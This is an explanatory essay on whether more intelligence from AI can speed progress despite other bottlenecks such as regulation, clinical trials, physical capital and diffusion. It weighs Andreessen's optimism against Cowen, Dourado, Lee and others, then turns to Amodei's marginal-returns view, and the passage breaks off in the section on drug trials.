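# Bottlenecks other than intelligence: can AI by itself solve humanity's problems?

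## Andreessen's case for AI, and what he says stands in its way

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cure diseases, end poverty or speed up science often reason that these problems persist because they are hard to think through, so machines that think well will solve them. Others answer that the thinking is often the quick part. A new drug has to go through trials, a power line needs permits, and a peace treaty needs governments that want peace. The American investor Marc Andreessen made one of the best-known arguments for the first view in 2023. In 2024, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took a position between the two, examining field by field what more intelligence could and could not speed up.

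Four terms recur in the dispute. Intelligence is general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the whole result, so that improving the others helps little. A complement is another input that intelligence needs to produce a result, such as laboratory time, data, energy or legal permission. The marginal return to intelligence is how much adding intelligence advances a task when everything else stays the same. If a laboratory has ideas for fifty drugs but equipment to test only five a year, the equipment is the bottleneck. A cleverer chemist can pick a better five but cannot test a sixth before the next year.

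### The argument of 2023

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023. The firm invests in AI companies, and he ends the essay by promising to back the people who build them. He first makes a short case for AI, then spends most of the essay replying to people who fear it.

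Andreessen says the most validated conclusion of social science is that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, including school, work, income, creativity, health, longevity, leadership, settling conflicts, handling money and raising children. He writes that people used intelligence to build the modern world, and that without it everyone would still be living in mud huts and farming for subsistence. He puts the gain in living standards at about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years but gives no source for the figure. He then presents AI as a way to "profoundly augment human intelligence". If intelligence improves all these things, and AI adds to intelligence, then AI can improve everything people care about.

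Andreessen expects every child to have an endlessly patient AI tutor, and every adult to have an AI assistant that also acts as coach, adviser and therapist. He says scientists, artists, engineers, doctors and leaders will each have an AI collaborator. He thinks helping leaders may matter most, because a better decision by an official or a chief executive affects everyone under them. He also expects faster productivity growth, higher wages and more new medicines. He expects fewer deaths in war, since commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions under pressure. His most ambitious examples are curing all diseases and achieving interstellar travel.

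He has since offered some evidence for the tutors. In *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, he cited Bloom's "2 sigma" effect, a finding that one-to-one teaching raises a pupil's results by two standard deviations. He described this as a move from the 50th percentile to the 99th. Bloom's tutors were human, so while his result is a good reason to try AI tutors, it doesn't show whether they work as well.

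### From clever people to capable societies

The weak point in Andreessen's argument is its move from individuals to societies. Studies that find intelligent people do better mostly compare people who live at the same time and have much the same hospitals, courts, laboratories and power stations. They measure the advantage of being cleverer than one's neighbours. Andreessen's argument depends on what happens when everyone has more intelligence to draw on but the hospitals and laboratories stay the same, which these studies don't measure.

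Some of the advantages on his list would shrink in that case. Occupational status is largely a ranking, so a whole population cannot move up it together. Everyone could live longer at once, but an intelligent person may outlive the neighbours by making better use of existing medicine, for example by noticing a symptom early or keeping to a treatment. That is little evidence of how fast a more intelligent society would find new medicines.

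Studies of individuals can also understate the social benefits of intelligence, which would support Andreessen's case. A scientist who invents a vaccine keeps only a small share of its value, so a study of salaries would understate what her intelligence was worth. His remark about leaders follows the same logic. The social effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the findings about individuals suggest.

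Andreessen's historical argument is stronger because it concerns whole societies, but it shows only that intelligence was necessary for civilisation, as food and fuel were. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accepts the great rise in living standards but adds that most of it came in the past hundred years. That timing is a problem for the idea that intelligence is the lever. People 4,000 years ago were born with much the same brains as people in 1900, so something besides native intelligence must have decided when the rise came. A defender can reply that knowledge accumulates, that far more educated minds are at work now, and that both facts are products of intelligence. This is a fair reply, and if it is right, millions of artificial minds could matter a great deal. But the accumulation also included steam engines, fertiliser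 plants and electrical grids, which took decades to build and spread, and there is no historical case in which intelligence multiplied while such things stayed the same.

Jacobs is harsher about the passage on war. He writes that nations that go to war kill large numbers of people because they want to, not because they lack information, and that advanced AI would help them do it. He overstates this a little, because some wars start or drag on through miscalculation, and better advice might shorten those. But his point holds for leaders who understand what they are doing and want to do it. Intelligence helps people achieve their aims, and when two sides have opposed aims, giving both better advisers does not obviously make peace more likely.

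Having an intelligent machine to consult is also different from being intelligent, though Andreessen's later remarks somewhat support his case. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), a public interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, he pointed to a series of studies in which AI tools helped average workers more than highly skilled ones. Two years later he told Rachitsky that the best programmers he knows now feel ten times as good as they were, rather than twice. These accounts differ on who gains most, but in both of them the tools augment people. However, the gains are in tasks such as writing and programming, which a person can finish at a desk with little more than a computer, and curing a disease takes much more than that.

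### "Already illegal"

Andreessen's 2023 essay makes the benefits of AI depend on whether people are allowed to develop and use it, so he does not claim that intelligence alone is enough. He writes that AI will accelerate quickly "if we let it", and that it may bring the greatest economic boom of all time if society allows it to spread through the economy. He expects wages and output to go on rising together if markets function normally and firms can introduce technology freely. In discussing inequality, he says he thinks these conditions fail in housing, education and health care, which he describes as the sectors most resistant to new technology and the ones where government does most to keep it out.

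He had explained the thinking behind them three months earlier in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, where he wrote that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy" and soon will be for nearly all of it. He means that licensing rules, price setting, monopolies and captured regulators leave so little room for innovation that newcomers with better technology cannot enter the market, not that a statute bans AI by name.

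Andreessen starts from a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors, which he sorts into two groups. In the lightly regulated group, technology pushes prices down and quality up. In the other group, which covers education, health care, housing and anything else the government provides or controls, prices rise while the technology, he says, stagnates. He imagines this ending with a wall-sized television that costs $100 and a four-year degree that costs $1 million.

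Andreessen also argues that as these prices diverge, regulated goods take up a growing share of spending. Suppose households spend $50 on regulated goods and $50 on other goods. If the price of the regulated goods doubles, the price of the others halves, and people keep buying the same quantities, they now spend $100 on the first group and $25 on the second. The regulated share of spending rises from 50% to 80%. If the prices keep diverging, the share keeps rising, and Andreessen puts its limit at 99% of the economy. He concludes that AI cannot raise overall unemployment, even if the old fears about machines and jobs are correct this time, because AI will not be used in the sectors where most of the money is spent.

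Andreessen's arithmetic holds as long as people don't buy far more of the goods that become cheap, but his explanation is less certain. Hospitals adopted scanners, surgical robots and many new drugs in the same decades that care became more expensive, so "stagnant" is too strong a word. Economists also have a rival explanation for the same price chart, called cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending even without legal barriers. If that account is even partly right, repealing the rules would free less of the economy than Andreessen expects.

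Andreessen's two essays fit together well on jobs, and he seems to have planned it that way. In the pmarca essay he promised to return soon to the standard economic arguments against technological unemployment, and in June he did. His combined argument is that workers are safe either way, because cheaper goods will create new demand and new jobs if society admits AI, and the old jobs will stay if society shuts it out.

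Andreessen's two essays are harder to reconcile on progress. If the regulated sectors really are closed to AI and on their way to 99% of the economy, the boom in the June essay has almost nowhere to happen. One can read the June essay as a statement of what AI could do and the March essay as a forecast of what people will permit, and the words "if we let it" support that reading. But he writes most of the June promises in a plain future tense (every child *will* have a tutor), and several of them concern education and medicine, which he had called off limits in March. A new medicine can't get around the restrictions, but a tutor perhaps can, since a parent can install one on a laptop without asking a school, as Andreessen told Cowen he had done for his eight-year-old son.

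### The regulator's queue and the hairdresser's licence

In January 2024, Cowen told Andreessen that if AI tripled the rate of drug discovery, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs, would have more work than it could handle. Cowen, who has other reasons for doubting that AI will transform the economy quickly, asked what government should do. Andreessen answered that the FDA should also use AI, to help evaluate the drug designs that companies bring to it. He added that the agency should be doing this even if nobody were using AI to discover drugs.

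This is a good answer to the question Cowen asked. Applications queue because there are too few skilled people to read them, and AI can do that reading. But the answer doesn't address the clinical trials that come before an application, when the company gives the drug to patients and records what happens to them.

Andreessen also told Cowen that "stagnation is a choice", and so is decline. He blamed much of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the 1960s on layers of regulation. His clearest example was energy. He said the country could start on a thousand nuclear plants tomorrow, a number he credits to a plan of Richard Nixon's, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not prevent it. He did not want to abolish every rule, however, and he used the FDA's approval power as an argument against special AI laws, since a drug designed by AI already needs the same approval as any other.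 He saw no "magic bullet" for speeding things up, only start-ups that attack established industries from the edges and occasionally win.

By 2026 Andreessen was more excited about the technology and more pessimistic about how it would be received. He told Rachitsky that AI is the philosopher's stone the alchemists never found, because it turns the most common thing in the world, sand, into the rarest, thought. He also said that many people in his industry are wrong to think AI will simply sweep the world, because it is entering an economy where productivity has grown for fifty years at about half the pace of 1940 to 1970.

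He went further in Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, a podcast interview from April 2026. He said that a hairdresser in California needs 900 hours of certified training, and that about 35% of the economy requires some kind of professional certificate. American dockworkers, who he said number 25,000, went on strike against automation and won commitments from dock owners not to install more of it. He said public schools are a government monopoly whose teachers oppose AI, so what happens in the classroom is "never going to change", though parents and founders can start new schools outside the system. He concluded that the utopians and the doomers are both far too optimistic about how quickly change will come, because both assume that eight billion people will change their behaviour as soon as a machine makes it possible.

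Two months later he spoke with Navin Girishankar at CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to his firm's summary of Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he thinks many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological, including regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. He now has some say over the first two because, as CSIS noted when it announced the event, he sits on the council that advises the US President on science and technology.

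Andreessen's position is fairly consistent. He treats the legal barriers as choices that people made and could reverse. His remarks about schools and dockworkers fit less well with this, because a choice that a well-organised group will defend for ever is not much easier to get round than a physical obstacle. He would be right to say that no law of nature requires the barrier, but a forecast still has to account for it.

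He does accept one physical limit, the supply of chips for AI itself. In the Latent Space interview he said that the whole chip supply chain is sold out for three or four years, and that today's models are worse than they would be if processors were ten times cheaper and more plentiful. He also acknowledged that robotics will need large amounts of real-world data, and that nobody yet fully understands how to gather it.

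Andreessen has said very little about the time that experiments take, which Amodei puts among his main limits. He does not discuss it in either of his 2023 essays, although one of them raises the prospect of curing all diseases, and when Cowen brought up drugs he talked about the regulator's workload. Even if he got everything he asks for, with AI reviewers at the FDA and no needless rules, a company testing whether its pill prevents heart attacks over five years would still have to give it to several thousand people and wait. An earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome could spare the company that wait, but researchers also have to follow patients for years to establish that such a sign is reliable.

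## The objection that other inputs set the pace

Many projects combine thinking with something slower, such as the five-year trial in developing a heart pill. If only the thinking speeds up, the project still takes at least as long as the slower part.

### The arithmetic

Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and suppose AI makes the thinking k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project then speeds up by a factor of

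1/((1−s) + s/k)

If thinking takes half the time (s = 0.5) and AI makes it ten times faster (k = 10), the whole project goes 1.82 times faster. At k = 100, it goes 1.98 times faster. No value of k doubles the project's speed, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. The limit on the overall speedup is 1/(1−s), so a project that is 90% thinking can go at most ten times faster.

The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but some can shrink. A chemist who predicts results better may need one round of experiments instead of six. The objection is strongest for steps that nobody can skip, such as a safety trial or a planning hearing.

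The same numbers can describe a whole economy. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose an economy combines intelligence (I) and physical capacity (P) with equal weights and an elasticity of one half. Its output is 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). If both inputs start at 1, multiplying intelligence by ten raises output to 1.82, and multiplying it by a hundred raises output to 1.98. As intelligence grows without limit, output approaches 2P, so doubling physical capacity raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.

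Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a fuller model on this idea in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper. Their intelligence sector contains tasks that people can do remotely, and their physical sector contains tasks that need someone present, including manual work, surgery and classroom teaching. AI can replace workers in the intelligence sector, who then move to the physical sector. With physical inputs fixed, output levels off however fast AI improves. In one simulation, where AI takes over every intelligence task within five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then flatten. If the stock of AI stays constant instead, wages rise at first and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. Doubling the physical capital makes wages rise faster early on and reach a higher peak.

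The levelling off follows from setting the elasticity below one. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical inputs directly, so they borrow a value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, and also try values from 0.5 to 0.9. The choice matters a great deal, as one can see by putting those values into the equal-weights formula with physical capacity fixed at 1:

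| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |

Every row has a ceiling, but a ceiling of 512 would hardly weaken Andreessen's argument, so the objection needs an elasticity well below one. The history of computing gives the objection some support. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

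### Four sectors that computers hardly changed

In his January 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado looked for the slow inputs sector by sector. In housing, he blames land-use policy. In energy, new wind farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health, he thinks AI could help most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market, but the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he calls industry dysfunction.

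Computers, the internet and smartphones removed none of these obstacles, and Dourado saw no reason to expect more from AI. The only industry he was sure it would disrupt was media, which has few legal barriers but makes up perhaps 2% of the world economy. He admitted that he had misjudged technology before. In 1998, he watched a clip of a surfer over a dial-up connection, at about one frame per second, and decided that online video would never work. He said he would have been right if he had predicted only that it would never do much for economic growth.

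Dourado and Andreessen largely agree that regulation is an obstacle, but Dourado expects it to remain one. His comparison with earlier computers is fair as long as AI is a tool that people in these sectors can use or ignore. AI can do more than those computers could, including drafting a rezoning plan and answering every objection to it. But a homeowner who doesn't want a tower next door isn't objecting for lack of analysis, and she can use AI to write her objection.

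In 2024, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told Cowen that he saw a contradiction in this kind of pessimism. In *Tyler Cowen*, Patel says that people who study progress believe better rules and institutions could raise growth quickly, yet Cowen believes that billions of extra minds, the smartest and most conscientious available, would barely change it. Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that law, government and the energy supply would limit what the extra minds could do.

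The arithmetic supports Cowen here. In the project that is half thinking, a reform that halves the time for everything else makes the whole project 1.33 times faster. If AI has already made the thinking a hundred times faster, the same reform raises the project's overall speed-up from 1.98 to 3.92, nearly doubling it. Reform can therefore matter a lot even when extra minds matter little, and AI makes the reform more valuable.

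But Cowen also has to assume that the extra minds cannot bring about the reform themselves. Patel thinks they could at least help, since AIs would write the best reports the FDA has ever seen. Cowen told him to sit in on a committee at a mid-tier state university that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum. The committee will produce a report, he said, and "the report will not be bottlenecked". He means that institutions can easily get reports written but have trouble getting people to act on them.

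Others expect competition to remove the barriers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against growth of 30% a year or more. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. However, England was trying to stop foreigners from using its machines, whereas zoning boards restrict people at home, and rich countries have put up with that for decades. Their argument works only if a country that drops such rules pulls far enough ahead to frighten the others into following.

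### Cost disease and the weakest link

Cowen's own argument, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), depends less on laws than on people. It begins with cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Mozart's day. When factories become more productive and raise pay, concert halls have to raise pay too or lose their musicians, so tickets become more expensive. Sectors where productivity grows slowly come to take a larger share of spending, which lowers overall growth. Suppose half the economy grows at 10% a year and the other half at 1%, so the whole grows at 5.5%. Once the slow part accounts for 80% of spending, as the regulated goods did in Andreessen's price example, overall growth drops to 2.8%, even though the fast part still grows at 10%.

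Cowen told Patel that government, health care, education and non-profits make up about half the American economy, and that replacing the organisations that fail to use AI would take about thirty years. Patel objected that cost disease comes from a shortage of workers. He said a barber's pay rises because the barber could work elsewhere, but with AI every barbershop could have a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a wider problem. If an economy has five inputs and gets much more of one, the other four become tighter constraints, and adding more of the first is worth less. Patel is right about wages if AI can do the barber's whole job, including the physical work. Even then, Cowen's wider point holds, but only as long as some other input is scarce.

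Cowen also uses the O-ring model. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the model is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The standard version multiplies the quality of all the steps together. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products work. Perfecting nine of the steps raises that to 95%, and further work on those nine adds nothing. Cowen prefers a harsher version in which the worst performer sets the level for the whole team, as when a basketball side keeps attacking the weakest defender. He expects that humans will soon be the worst performers, and that most of the improvement in a better model will therefore be wasted when it works with people. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that a machine can do alone. The argument therefore applies only as long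 as a human stays on the team, which is in large part up to employers, customers and regulators.

Cowen repeats the point about FDA drug approval that he had made to Andreessen. Still, he told Patel that a drug that used to take twenty years might take ten. That is a large gain, and about what the formula gives when thinking accounts for half the total time.

His figure for the whole economy, which he calls very much a guess, is an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. He bases it on two historical patterns: American growth has rarely strayed far from 2%, and new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, he says, arguably took up to forty years. He told Patel that the extra growth would "transform the entire world" over thirty or forty years. That seems too strong, since growth of 2.5% instead of 2% leaves an economy only about a fifth larger after forty years.

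Patel asked Cowen to imagine a farmer in 2000 BC who is told that growth will one day be ten or a hundred times faster, and who objects that there are bottlenecks. Cowen said he and the farmer would have agreed that it was going to take a long time. Such growth proved possible, but the farmer would have been right not to expect it in the next 3,700 years. Patel's example shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, while Cowen's forecast is about how long that takes.

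Erdil and Besiroglu use the same history to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count roughly one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. This suggests a 40% chance, but after looking at particular candidates, they put the real chance substantially lower.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most systematic argument that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and diffusion, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes as the changes in processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at each stage and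 expect the economic transformation to take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their forecast assumes that people and organisations remain in control of what AI does. The transformation would happen faster than they forecast if new firms, run mostly by AI, could replace existing ones without waiting for them to reorganise.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation devoted to these bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they reject the idea that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, but they also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree that clinical trials rather than drug discovery hold medicine back, and then ask how to make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. This usefully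 corrects the objection, which people often use to end the conversation. It also brings them closer to Andreessen, who also thinks people can change slow institutions.

### Clean water

People sometimes know how to solve a problem and still don't solve it. Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. Engineers know how to drill wells and treat water, but a working supply also takes money, maintenance, and officials and customers who meet their obligations for years. Cowen thinks rich countries are also held back by things other than intelligence, including in their ability to use strong AI.

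Patel replied that talent is scarcer than this suggests. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 to share among chips, finance and everything else, and AI could supply a thousand times as many. Cowen said that wages rise very little with IQ, and that success takes a combination of traits that few people have. Wages are weak evidence here, as the case of the vaccine inventor showed. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* offers better evidence for Cowen's view. It describes research by Fort and coauthors, who find that the returns to research have not fallen, but that trends affecting all firms have held back their growth. If so, a lack of ideas was not what slowed growth, and millions of new geniuses might not bring a boom.

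In the water example, utilities may fail because nobody has worked out how to run them where customers are poor and courts are weak. If so, AI might help a lot, for example by predicting which pumps will break or checking contracts for fraud. But if they fail because the people in charge gain from the present arrangement, better advice won't change much. Each explanation is probably true in some places. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi side with Cowen on this in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

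### Plumbers and factories

In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) accuses Andreessen of underestimating the physical world. Lee wrote in April 2023, six weeks before "Why AI Will Save the World", and was responding to Andreessen's 2011 essay on how software was "eating the world". In that essay, Andreessen named health care and education as ripe for disruption. Twelve years later, Lee observed, people were mostly going to the same schools and hospitals. Start-ups that used software to sell physical services had mostly struggled, and shares in the scooter company Bird had lost 97% of their value. Income per head in the United States had grown more between 1962 and 1992 than in the following thirty years, when the internet arrived.

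Lee expected AI to go the same way, because most of the economy provides physical goods and services such as homes, meals and haircuts. A machine that understood plumbing perfectly would still need a body that could climb a ladder and reach behind a sink. His examples of clumsy robots date from 2015 and early 2023, and robots have improved a good deal since, so that argument is weaker now. Two of his other arguments have weakened less. Even good robots take years to manufacture in large numbers, and many customers want a person to do the work. Lee, for example, would not leave his two-year-old with a robot babysitter, however safe it was.

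To show how fast an economy could build the machines, Patel pointed to China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades and at 15% in some years. Cowen answered that China started from about $200 per head and is still only a middle-income country. His answer works well against claims about how fast the richest countries can advance, since China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, but less well against claims about how fast people can build factories and power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu use China to make the latter kind of claim. They note that explosive growth would need only about double China's best rate, with AI helping to do the building.

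### When AI makes the scarce inputs

The ceiling of 2 depends on physical capacity staying the same, and many economists who expect fast growth start by dropping that assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu show how much dropping it matters even if AI never learns to do everything. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. The people and equipment it frees can move to the other half, which doubles the capacity there and raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, the same move raises the ceiling from 10 to 100.

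This assumes that freed inputs can do whatever work is left. A redundant analyst can retrain as a nurse but can't do the work of a scanner. The gain also happens only once, so annual growth depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise over eighteen years means growth of nearly 30% a year, but over fifty years it means just under 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's more ambitious argument is that AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate. A richer country can't double its number of adults by next year, but it can buy twice as many chips and robots. These produce more output, which pays for more chips and robots. At 2023 hardware prices, and with software as efficient as the human brain, they estimate that an AI could replace a worker for about $15,000. In their model, growth then passes 30% a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output. But they leave out the cost of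 robot bodies, which is the subject of Lee's argument. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek similarly conclude from a review of economic models that full automation of production, with machines that can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically.

Such an economy would eventually run short of some input. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before energy or land ran out, and that scarce inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth. They still put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

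How soon growth speeds up depends on the last tasks that only people can do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower if machines had taken over no new tasks since then. They got their list of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement heroic. When they project the historical pattern forward, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. When they assume instead that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

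Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the writer thinks automation will come sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an even faster rise in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With AI doing all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. They say bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances fast enough. If it doesn't, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that only humans can do take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace.

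All of these models measure output, and an economy can grow very fast without curing a particular disease any sooner. Robots could build a thousand laboratories and run a thousand trials at the same time. That would help a great deal if the difficulty were choosing among a thousand drugs, but each five-year trial would still take five years.

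## Amodei's middle position: marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei agrees that some experiments cannot be sped up, but he still expects AI to defeat most diseases within about ten years of becoming powerful enough. He gave his reasons in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how the world could look if AI goes well. He runs a company that sells AI, but he used to do research in biology and neuroscience, the fields where his forecasts are most detailed.

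Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can order materials, operate laboratory equipment and give people instructions. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he counts the years in his forecasts from the day such a system exists.

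### Planes and pilots

Amodei rejects two extreme views. The first is that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days, as each system builds a better one and together they solve everything. He answers that people would still have to build hardware and run experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster. He names Cowen as a careful thinker who has raised the second view, but doubts that Cowen fully holds it.

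To find the truth between them, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. If an air force has a hundred planes and sixty pilots, another pilot puts another plane in the air. Once it has a hundred pilots, the next one adds nothing until the air force buys another plane. Amodei wants people to ask, for each task, how much greater intelligence helps and how soon.

Amodei lists five things that can limit how much extra intelligence helps. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so developing a cancer cure may take some minimum amount of time. The second is data. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a bigger accelerator.

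Some systems are also too complex to predict, such as three bodies orbiting one another under gravity. Small measurement errors in such systems grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only three days. Amodei's fourth limit is people, including their laws, habits and governments. For instance, supersonic flight works, but regulation has kept it from having much effect. The last limit is physical law, since no amount of intelligence can make anything travel faster than light.

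Most of these limits are firm at first and loosen later. A clever enough AI could help to build the bigger accelerator, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn, or help to reform clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to severely limit what AI can achieve in the early years. He expects AI to get around more and more of these limits over time, though never the laws of physics. Cowen could accept nearly all of this. He and Amodei disagree about how long the early years will last, and the framework can't settle that because forecasters still have to guess the answers to the questions it raises.

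In a footnote, Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but the other limits would eventually cap its effect on the world.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

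That calculation works only if the rest of biology speeds up as much as the great discoveries do. If those discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth. Amodei gets 100 years by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the discoveries.

Amodei offers three reasons for thinking that a lack of intelligence limits such discoveries. One is that the same few people often make several of them, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. This does suggest skill, but a scientist who makes one famous discovery also gets money, equipment and the best students, which make a second one more likely.

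He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Much of that time went into collecting data, and Amodei himself lists the need for data as a limit on what intelligence can achieve. Researchers noticed the strange repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody demonstrated until 2007 that they belong to an immune system. The clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 1987 biologists had few virus genomes to compare. Once they understood the immune system, they needed only about five more years to make the editor. Amodei's other example is mRNA vaccines, which he says the scientific community was slow to support, but a smarter inventor might have had the same trouble getting a grant.

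His third reason is that successful projects are often small, scrappy or afterthoughts, so ingenuity must matter more than money. But small projects that fail are seldom remembered. If thousands fail for each one that works, the number of attempts may matter more than the ingenuity behind each. Genome sequencing, which is on his list, also owes much to a public project that cost billions of dollars. AlphaFold, the AI for predicting protein structures that he offers as proof of principle, was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years.

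Together, these reasons make it likely that more intelligence would speed up discovery considerably, but they don't establish a factor of ten, which Amodei calls a guess.

His forecast for cancer also goes a little beyond what his own method supports. He says death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, so human science is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years. He thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, but even 95% would take nearly 150 years at the current pace. Scientists without AI may also achieve less in a century than the trend suggests, because, as an OpenAI paper points out, the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years.

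Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, though he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because doing more things at once doesn't make each one finish sooner. Suppose a treatment needs three successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting eighteen months. It will take four and a half years whether the AI is working on ten treatments or ten thousand. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so a country of geniuses could pursue them at the same time. But making a hundred years of progress in one year would require nearly everything to work the first time.

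The science writer Niko McCarty thinks Amodei gives too little attention to laboratory work. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly all molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish.

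McCarty thinks biologists need cheaper DNA, faster-growing bacteria and better measurements of living cells before AI can deliver what Amodei promises. Amodei would reply that a powerful AI could invent these things, since he imagines it as a biologist who designs and directs experiments, not as software for analysing other people's data. Both are partly right. An AI could suggest faster methods straight away, but someone would still have to test them at the old speed. For example, it could suggest *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that McCarty mentions because it divides every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20.

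### How many tries fit into a decade

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how quickly people can test new drugs. He concedes that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work: the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

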